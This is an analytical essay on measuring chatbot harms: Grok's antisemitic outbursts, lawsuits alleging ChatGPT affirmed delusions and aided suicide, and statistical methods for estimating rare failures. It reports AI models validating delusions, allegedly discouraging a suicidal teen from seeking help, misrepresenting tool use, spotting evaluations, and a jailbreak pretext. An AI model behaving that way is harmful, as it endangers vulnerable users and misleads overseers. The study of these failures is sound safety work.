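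These incidents are strong evidence about xAI as an operator. Someone at xAI made a harmful change to the prompt in February, in May and in July, the last less than two months after the company promised to review such changes. In their letter, members of Congress asked what checks xAI had introduced in May and whether its tests before the July release had shown any warning signs. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech had already raised the question of insufficient testing in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide*. Even a short trial on real X threads would have had a good chance of catching the July problem, since users ran into it within hours.

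The evidence about the model is weaker because the decisive comparison is missing, but I don't think the prompt alone explains the posts. Before July, Grok could reject a myth about Jews in Hollywood. That answer looked like the result of good training, yet a few vague sentences about tone and candour were enough to reverse it. A model that is aligned for reasons that hold up in new situations should stay aligned when it is told to be engaging.

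### Since July 2025

There seem to be no reports up to November 2026 of Grok again producing unprompted antisemitic posts on a similar scale. It caused a different scandal in August 2026, when it falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination, then attributed its behaviour to a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). If that explanation is right, someone planted the instructions and the case is adversarial, but a chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

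In November Grok was in the news for criticising Musk's association with a Nazi, according to the title of Landymore (2026), *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised system prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok had empirical evidence for them. If that instruction stayed in use, the apparent lack of another antisemitic outburst suggests that the instruction wasn't enough by itself to cause the July posts.

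The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, ran more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025 and scored how well they recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist material. Grok came last with 21 points out of 100 and Claude came first with 80, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel, in *Дослідження*. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots* adds that Grok was especially weak in longer dialogues and with images and documents. The testers supplied the hateful material, so the low score shows that Grok often failed to challenge such material, not that it produced it unprompted.

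*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found nothing wrong with Grok's default view of Nazism. In the study, simulated users asked several chatbots whether Nazism was evil. One user complained that history judges the Nazis "way too harshly", and Grok, GPT, Claude and Gemma all gave that user the strongest possible condemnation at every turn. But the users asked about Nazism directly, and Grok could probably have passed the same test on the private tab in July 2025, while its public account was praising Hitler.

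## Long ChatGPT conversations with users in crisis

Like Grok, ChatGPT can answer a direct question well and still behave badly in a real conversation. If someone asks in the abstract how to treat a person with delusions or suicidal thoughts, it gives sound advice. But in long conversations it affirmed some users' delusions and responded dangerously to others who were thinking about suicide. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but called these cases rare.

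### Two cases and what the families allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026) summarises Oregon's own complaint against the company, which repeats some of the parents' allegations. Oregon alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam practical help with his preparations and helped him hide injuries from earlier attempts. When he said he wanted to leave evidence where someone might find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly discouraged him.

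OpenAI argued in its November 2025 court response that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of service, and that he had got around the safeguards by saying he was "building a character" for a story. These arguments appear in Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter post that strongly favours the family.

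Both sides could be right about the facts, since a chatbot can recommend a hotline 100 times and still give a disastrous answer once. The complaint's count of 1,275 mentions of suicide is less informative than it sounds, because every hotline referral presumably mentions suicide too. The alleged reply about the evidence matters much more.

If Adam did present some requests as fiction, the replies to those requests were not entirely unprompted. But his statement that he hoped someone would stop him is hard to read as fiction. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. If so, the software detected the danger despite any pretext, and the conversations still continued.

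The second case involves delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother and himself in August 2025. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, his estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that people he knew were trying to assassinate him, and eventually that his mother was trying to kill him. Unlike someone attempting a jailbreak, a person with delusions pushes a chatbot towards agreement just by describing the world as he sees it.

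Lawyers for one side selected most of these excerpts and had good reason to choose the worst. The excerpts may be accurate, but they can't show how ChatGPT behaved in the rest of the conversations.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits from across California, including Raine v. OpenAI, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to the order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the petition and Adam's father opposed it. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law say in *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* that the cases will proceed together in San Francisco. Five of the eight cases discussed in the petition include wrongful death claims, and two involve minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated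 as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

A federal judge ruled in April 2026 that the Soelberg estate's suit could proceed alongside a state suit on behalf of the estate of Soelberg's mother. The judge was deciding whether the suits overlapped too much, and made no finding about what ChatGPT had done.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October, mainly accusing the company of making unfounded safety claims, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Oregon followed on 17 November, seeking at least $2 billion. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

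The Raines argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. A court can decide that claim without determining why the model wrote what it did, so even a verdict against OpenAI might reveal little about the model's dispositions. The chat logs that emerge in litigation could still be very useful.

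An October 2026 suit shows the value of those logs. Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after stopping her medication, allegedly on a schedule that GPT-4o wrote. The New York Times reviewed her chat history and found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. Her parents allege that ChatGPT sometimes reassured her when it should have urged her to get medical help. If their account is right, the model had many chances to correct itself.

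### How many users are in distress

The lawsuits concern a small number of people. Among all people who use ChatGPT in a given week, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI didn't convert these percentages into people. The petition in the California cases says that ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, which gives

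700,000,000 × 0.0007 = 490,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania

700,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,050,000 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent

each week. The October numbers were probably higher, because ChatGPT was growing fast. The two groups also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

These figures count users in distress and don't measure how many received a harmful reply. Most of the million may have received good replies. The figures also don't suggest that ChatGPT caused the distress, since any population this large includes many people considering suicide.

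The estimates are uncertain because the conditions are so rare. OpenAI compares the problem to medical screening, where even an accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a share π of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, the detector catches a fraction r of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of everyone else, the share it flags is

r × π + f × (1 − π)

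Suppose r is 80% and f is 0.03%. A flagged share of 0.07% then means that about 0.05% of users truly show signs. If f is 0.06% instead, the true share is only about 0.0125%, a quarter as large. OpenAI published neither error rate, so the half-million figure could be much too high or much too low.

### How often the replies fell short

OpenAI published separate figures on the quality of replies. On 3 October 2025 it had updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 mental health clinicians. It compared the updated model with older models in three ways.

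| Type of conversation | Fall in substandard replies in real traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Acceptable replies on a hard automated test, August → October | Fall in undesired replies according to clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

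OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests behind the 27% score around cases that existing models were getting wrong. This made a low starting score almost inevitable and probably exaggerates the improvement. The score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 mishandled three-quarters of conversations with delusional users in August.

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated test did. On psychosis and mania, the test's failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%, while clinicians saw 39% fewer undesired replies than from GPT-4o. If anything, the clinicians' comparison should have shown the larger improvement, because the automated test's baseline was August's GPT-5, which OpenAI had already said handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the conversations differed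 and pairs of clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, the clinicians' figure is the safer guide to how much the model improved.

OpenAI reported only a relative fall for real traffic, so those figures don't give a harm rate either. If 1% of the 1,050,000 people with signs of suicidal planning received a substandard reply each week before the update, a 65% fall would reduce their number from 10,500 to about 3,700. If the share had been 20%, the same fall would leave 73,500. OpenAI also counted any reply that did not "fully comply" with its guidelines as substandard, which could include both replies that encouraged a suicidal person and replies that only omitted a hotline.

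Outsiders have published some absolute figures, but only for small tests. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sent ChatGPT for Teens more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In 25% of cases the replies offered no resources, according to Oregon's complaint. A Hugging Face researcher's team told GPT-5 that they felt overwhelmed and needed it to listen. It wrote 710 words of advice without suggesting that they talk to another person, according to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem*. Leaving out a hotline is much less serious than the replies in the lawsuits, but these tests show that ChatGPT can also respond poorly in short conversations.

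### What happens as the conversation gets longer

The failures seem to get worse in longer conversations. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in the month the Raines sued, that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" in long interactions. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long time it might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

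As with Bing Chat's hostility, each reply that affirms a user's delusion probably makes another such reply more likely. But Bing Chat's users usually noticed that something was wrong because the chatbot insulted them. A user whose delusions ChatGPT confirms may feel finally understood, and is unlikely to complain or leave.

Microsoft limited Bing to 5 turns. OpenAI added reminders to take breaks. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it also announced that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. If GPT-4o did write Wan's medication schedule in January 2026, this routing didn't protect her, perhaps because the system treated her questions as medical.

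OpenAI also started testing long conversations directly. For the October 2025 update, it collected conversations that were based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them, and it reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable. It didn't say whether this was a percentage of replies or of conversations. If each reply had an independent 95% chance of being safe, a conversation with 50 replies would be safe throughout only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰).

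OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further tests, in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. A request might look ordinary by itself but alarming after what the user said an hour earlier. OpenAI trained its models to make this connection, and safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% when the danger was to other people.

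These gains suggest that the earlier result was less reassuring than it looked. A score of 95% can't rise by half, so the 2026 scenarios must have been harder for the model than the 2025 ones. If the 50% is relative to the previous score, the model had responded safely at most two-thirds of the time before the update. (The limit wouldn't apply if OpenAI meant that failures fell by half.)

Warning signs can also be spread over several conversations. OpenAI now has a separate model write "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later chat. In tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in May 2026, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI again did not report the scores before and after.

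### The joint evaluation by Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI wrote and graded all of these tests itself. But for a few weeks in June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models.

The researchers had a version of Claude Opus 4, trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, play the user. Working from about 250 starting ideas, it invented a situation, often wrote a system prompt, and talked to the model under test. An ordinary copy of Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations for traits such as sycophancy and support for delusions, usually without being told which model it was grading. The researchers averaged the scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns, counting both sides' messages, and another 250 of 80 turns.

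All the models sometimes validated what looked like delusional beliefs, often from simulated users with symptoms of psychosis or mania. Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did this especially often. In one conversation, a simulated user who had stopped taking psychiatric medication claimed that people like her could put out streetlights by walking under them. GPT-4.1 replied that it was "honored to witness this moment of discovery, empowerment, and connection".

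OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best and was the only one without a general sycophancy problem. But when the system prompt emphasised empathy, o3 validated a simulated cancer patient's belief that an oncologist was poisoning them, and kept doing so as the supposed plot grew to include several murders and organised crime.

Bowman and colleagues are less clear about o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. They rate it in their summary as at least as well aligned overall as the Claude models, but describe it in their detailed results as worse on many measures. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3 about helping with misuse, such as planning attacks, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated.

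GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the California lawsuits, was not one of the two worst models for delusions. The researchers tested it without ChatGPT's saved memories or product instructions, and after OpenAI had withdrawn the most sycophantic version, so the GPT-4o that people used in ChatGPT may have done worse. Still, the results make it unlikely that the problem was limited to GPT-4o or to OpenAI. Anthropic's finding that its own best model was among the worst is also easier to trust than a favourable result would have been.

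The test can't show how often these failures happen to real people. Claude invented the users, and Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores are meaningless because they depend on which situations Claude explored. The most useful finding is that the models generally began by questioning the delusion and suggesting that the user seek help, but became encouraging after the user had ignored this for a few turns.

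### Does the model know better?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI, think these failures reveal something about the models' motives. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the book's website, they argue that ignorance can't explain the failures. Language models readily recognise that encouraging someone's psychosis is harmful and will say that it is unethical, but "They do it anyway." Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a model can know what friendly behaviour is without being friendly. They suspect that it is pursuing something else, such as a particular kind of user satisfaction that feeding a delusion sometimes produces.

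Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the models have the relevant general knowledge, but knowledge that a model can use in one context may not be active in another. They raise this possibility themselves, suggesting that ChatGPT might in some sense forget what it knows when it is six hours into a conversation with someone close to psychosis. They admit that they can only speculate about which explanation is correct.

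The possibility is realistic because the two situations give the model very different text to continue. Someone who asks how to help a delusional man has already told the model that the man is delusional. When the man is the user, he describes his discoveries as facts, perhaps for weeks, and the model has to recognize that he is ill before it can apply what it knows about delusions. OpenAI gives the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The company said that ChatGPT, as of August 2025, might not recognize the danger or might think the user was playing.

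The joint evaluation is a problem for the simplest version of this reply. Models that begin by suggesting professional help have evidently detected that something is wrong, yet they change their behaviour later in the same conversation. Either they gradually stop detecting the danger as the user's version of events fills more of the text, or they still detect it and give way because the user didn't like their advice. The second possibility is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, but it doesn't require a very strange motive. Training on user approval can teach a model to give way, as OpenAI's April 2025 update did.

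OpenAI's safety summaries are short factual notes about earlier danger. If a model behaves more safely after receiving one, that is some evidence that it failed partly because it lacked the information when it needed it. The evidence is limited because OpenAI also trained the model to use the notes, and because a new chat may contain no trace of the earlier warning signs, whereas a single long conversation may still contain everything the user said.

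Researchers could separate the explanations better by taking long conversations in which a model has begun to affirm a delusion and asking the model, at that point, whether the user might be unwell and what a good reply would do. If the model answered badly, its knowledge would not have been active. If it answered well and then stopped affirming the delusion, the question would have brought the knowledge back. If it answered well but kept affirming the delusion, neither ignorance nor forgetting would be a good explanation, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have a much stronger case.

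## How rare the failures were, and what clean tests can rule out

How often a chatbot affirms a delusion is a separate question from why it does so. A harm rate is the share of messages, conversations or users in which a defined harmful output occurs, and it means little unless the unit is stated. Companies count different things. Microsoft gave the share of Bing conversations that were long, OpenAI gave the share of weekly users who showed signs of a crisis, and OpenAI's harassment figure for GPT-5.4 is a share of replies.

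### Messages, conversations and users

Suppose that a chatbot insults the user in one reply out of 100,000, that every conversation has 10 replies, and that every user has five conversations a week. If the insults occur independently of each other, the chance that a conversation contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. A user receives 50 replies a week, so about 1 user in 2,000 is insulted in any given week, and about 2.6% of users over a year. A company that wanted to sound reassuring could quote the first of these figures and a critic could quote the last, and both would be describing the same chatbot.

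OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If we assume, for illustration, that each user receives 50 replies a week and that one reply in 100,000 is an insult, users would receive 60 billion replies a week, including 600,000 insults. Nearly every insult would go to a different person.

But failures often come in runs, as Bing's did. If every reply in an affected conversation is insulting, the same 600,000 insults fill only 60,000 conversations. If the same users are also insulted in all five of their conversations, perhaps because a saved memory triggers it, only 12,000 people are affected. The rate per reply is 1 in 100,000 in each case, but the number of people affected differs by a factor of 50. For a delusion that a chatbot reinforces over several weeks, the number of people affected matters most, and the rate per reply is a poor guide to it.

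### The rule of three

Developers usually try to show that a failure is rare by testing for it and not finding it. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which n independent tests would have only a 5% chance of all coming out clean:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

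By the rule of three, 10,000 clean tests put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. A billion conversations would produce up to 300,000 failures within that bound, but the true number could also be zero, and the tests can't show which. To lower the bound to 10 failures in a billion conversations, the developer would need 300 million clean tests.

This also assumes that the grader checking the replies recognises every failure. If the grader catches only a fraction r of them, the bound rises to 3/(rn), so a test whose grader misses half could not rule out 600,000 failures.

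### Why real use breaks the assumption

The rule of three works only if the tests are independent random samples of real use, and chatbot tests rarely are. A developer might generate 10,000 test conversations from 100 templates. If a failure depends mainly on the template, the conversations are closer to 100 independent tests than to 10,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% instead of 0.03%.

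Tests can also leave out a kind of conversation altogether, as Microsoft's polite simulated user left out arguments. Suppose that 99% of real conversations resemble the tests and 1% do not. The tests put no limit on failures in that 1%, so the upper bound on the overall rate is

0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0103

or 10.3 million failures in a billion conversations. Nobody would expect every unusual conversation to fail. But running more tests of the same kind shrinks only the first term, which is already the smaller one by far.

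Real use also changes after testing ends. Grok 4 gave its surname as "Hitler" because of a meme that was about a day old when xAI released the model, so a test from the previous week would have missed this. Williams and colleagues tracked ChatGPT's misbehaviour weekly and found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. Whatever the cause, a rate that OpenAI measured in one month might not hold in the next.

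Models can also often tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious features such as exam-style questions. A model that can spot a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. But the model also discussed oversight unprompted, in its written reasoning for 62% of the tests for scheming and only 0.12% of real conversations.

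### What a single report can show

With a public report the problem is reversed, because there is one known failure and an unknown number of conversations. Vidhay Reddy's exchange with Gemini is the obvious example. If λ is the number of such reports to expect over some period, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k reports is

e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

The 95% interval for λ after one report runs from the value that makes one or more reports barely plausible to the value that makes one or fewer barely plausible. Allowing 2.5% at each end,

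1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 gives λ ≈ 0.025

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025 gives λ ≈ 5.6

The upper end is about 220 times the lower, so one report gives very little information about the rate, even if everyone who receives such a message publishes it.

Most people who receive such a message probably don't publish it. If one recipient in 100 does, each report stands for about 100 messages, and the interval runs from 2.5 to about 560 messages. Suppose that Gemini had a billion conversations in the period, which is another invented figure. The best estimate would then be 1 in 10 million conversations, but any rate from about 1 in 400 million to 1 in 1.8 million would be plausible. If one recipient in 10,000 publishes, all of these rates are 100 times higher. Nobody knows what share of recipients publish. Reddy's sister was sitting next to him and posted the conversation, but someone alone might just have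 closed the window.

The rate could also be near the low end. People are discussing Gemini's message because someone reported it, and they aren't discussing the many frightening messages that other chatbots could have sent but didn't. Suppose there are 40 combinations of chatbot and failure, each with an expected 0.025 reports a year. Together they will produce one report a year on average, and that case will become famous. An analyst who looks only at the famous case will overestimate how often that chatbot fails that way.

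### Do screenshots exaggerate hostility?

One reader of Hubinger's list of Bing conversations objected that it wildly over-represented hostile replies. The reader guessed that most of what Bing did against Microsoft's wishes was more mundane, such as making up sources.

This is almost certainly true of screenshots in general. Suppose that out of a million conversations, 10,000 contain an invented source and 100 contain a threat. Half of the people who are threatened post a screenshot, but only one in 1,000 of those who get an invented source does. The public sees 50 threats and 10 invented sources, and might conclude that threats are five times as common as invented sources when they are one-hundredth as common.

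Hubinger replied that he had chosen the threats because they were serious and new compared with ChatGPT. That is a fair defence of the list, but it is not an estimate of frequency. Screenshots are better evidence for comparing chatbots than for estimating frequency, because ChatGPT's users had just as much reason to post a threat and few such posts appeared. The comparison still has a weakness, since people went looking for Sydney after newspapers wrote about it.

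Screenshots can also make a failure look rarer than it is. People whose delusions ChatGPT confirms are unlikely to complain, so screenshots probably understate how common that failure is compared with insults. Counting posts therefore can't show which of the two affects more people.

### How an average hides long conversations

Suppose that one conversation in ten is long, that 5% of long conversations go wrong, and that short ones never do. The overall failure rate is

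0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

or 0.5%. The company can truthfully say that 99.5% of conversations are fine, but a user who talks to the chatbot for hours every night faces a rate ten times the published one. If the company tests only short conversations, it will never find a failure, no matter how many tests it runs.

The overall failure rate can also fall without the chatbot becoming safer. If people have twice as many short conversations, the rate falls from 0.5% to about 0.26%, even though long conversations go wrong just as often as before.

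The share of conversations that are long understates how much of a chatbot's output they contain. If one in ten conversations is long, and long ones contain 50 replies each while short ones contain 5, the long ones account for 53% of all replies. Similarly, Microsoft said that only about 1% of Bing conversations had 50 or more messages, but those conversations made up much more than 1% of the messages. Publishing separate failure rates for short and long conversations would solve most of this problem and require no new data.

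### Forecasting from the worst queries

Some failures are too rare for ordinary sampling to find, and researchers have developed two main ways to estimate their rates. In the first, Jones and colleagues measured how often each query produces a bad reply. They used these measurements to identify the most dangerous queries and to work out how quickly the risk grows as testers try more queries.

The method takes the ten queries with the highest failure probabilities and converts each probability p into a score,

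ψ = −ln(−ln p)

It then fits a straight line to these scores and the logarithm of how rare each one is:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries rarer than any in the test. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as record floods.

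To illustrate the line with two points instead of ten, suppose that the worst query in 100 produces a bad reply with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have an exponent of about 2.7, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.8, which is a bad reply in roughly one attempt out of 60. A developer who saw no bad replies when testing 1,000 queries would therefore still have good reason to expect some after release.

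Jones and colleagues compared such forecasts with the results of much larger tests. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of the misuse cases. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did worse. Across the misuse experiments, it made the more dangerous error, underestimating the risk, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

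Those experiments involved people seeking dangerous information, but another set is closer to unprompted failure. The researchers had Claude write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the assistants multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, to avoid being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. When no system prompt in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one, the errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18. Choosing a bad answer to a multiple-choice question is also fairly different from threatening a user during an argument.

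The method can handle both of the imaginary chatbots from the first section. Chatbot B, which always fails on its trigger, shows up as a few queries with very high probabilities. For chatbot A, which has a small chance of failing on every request, the useful quantity is the chance of at least one failure across all n queries:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a failure probability of only 1 in 100,000, this comes to about 63%.

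The main weakness is how far the method would have to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test, but going from 1,000 test queries to the 60 billion weekly replies in the earlier example would take nearly eight, using a line fitted to ten points. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so their results don't show how well the method works when users start doing something new.

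### Estimating a probability without waiting for the event

The second approach began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), a paper from Christiano's group ARC. Wu and Hilton used the name "low probability estimation" for the problem of estimating how often a model produces a certain output, given an exact description of its inputs, even when the output is too rare to find by random sampling. A sample of 10,000 can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because in both cases the output will almost certainly never appear.

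One of their solutions, importance sampling, makes the dangerous inputs common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Suppose that one message in a million contains a certain piece of stray text, and that the model fails on half of those messages and no others. The true rate is 1 in 2 million. A tester adds the text to half of 1,000 test messages and sees about 250 failures. Because the text is 500,000 times as common in the test as in reality, each failure counts as only 1/500,000 of one:

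250 / 1,000 × 1/500,000 = 1/2,000,000

Testers have used a thousand tests to measure a rate that would normally take millions. But they had to know which text to add, and in a case like Gemini's nobody knows that. Wu and Hilton searched for inputs that might produce the rare output by using the model's internal gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the output.

Their other solution, activation extrapolation, estimates how often the rare output would occur without needing to observe a failure. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often that activity would go far enough to produce the output. The best version splits each recorded activity pattern into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, as if they were independent. About 65,000 recordings give over 4 billion artificial combinations, and the method counts how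 many would trigger the output.

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling and activation extrapolation on three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. They used about 4 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it could still work when searching for a failing input is hopeless.

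These methods are not ready for a commercial chatbot. The rare output in these experiments was always a single token, which a company could simply block, and the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, which look nothing like a conversation. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), reports that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs, so its estimate is zero. For a safety test, this is the worse direction to be wrong in, because it understates the risk. The follow-up instead breaks the rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities, so that six steps with a 10% chance each would give one in a million.

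### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

When failures are common enough, companies can measure their rate in real traffic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ways a conversation could disempower the user, such as by distorting their view of reality. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest on a scale from none to severe. The severe grade covered replies that confirmed a delusion or contained made-up information.

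Severe potential for reality distortion occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. In some of the severe cases they found, Claude responded "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN" to users who said relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them.

The figure represents about 1,140 conversations, so chance would shift it by only about 6% in either direction. Grading errors are a bigger concern. The grader was within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. The filter also dropped about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

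The filter removed users with malicious intent, so this figure is closer to a rate of unprompted failure than most published ones, but many of the remaining users were actively asking Claude to agree with them. The figure also measures how a conversation could affect someone's beliefs, whether or not it did. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, or acted on one, appeared in 0.048% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because people who act on bad advice don't always come back to mention it.

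Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, counting all three kinds, appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the conversations. Claude's average could therefore improve just because more programmers signed up. User ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

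### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI estimates how often a model will misbehave before releasing it. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they graded real replies in the same way to check the forecasts.

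In its first weeks of use, GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies. The Claude figure of 0.076% is 76 in every 100,000 conversations. That is about 15 times as high, but the two rates would be about the same if each conversation contained 15 replies and the failures were spread evenly. The definitions differ too, since the Claude figure includes made-up information, so these numbers can't show which chatbot is safer.

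The table gives some of the rates most relevant to the five cases, per 100,000 replies. It also includes the rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and falsely presents this as a search.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
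| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Five of these six forecasts were too low. The one for emotional reliance missed a rise to two and a half times the old rate, and the one for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21. Forecasts for other categories were often better, and the median error across several releases was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, but it beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can fix, rather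 than to changes in what users asked.

Even a perfect simulation would miss the rarest failures. OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 60 billion replies a week, a failure just below that limit would occur almost 300,000 times a week. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. One appearance might not be enough, since the researchers assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind of failure only if it appeared at least ten times. With a sample of about 700,000, they estimated that the smallest rate they could rule out for a new kind of misalignment was about 3 in 100,000. The rule of three would have given a bound nearly seven times lower, but it is valid only if the audit detects a failure the first time it appears.

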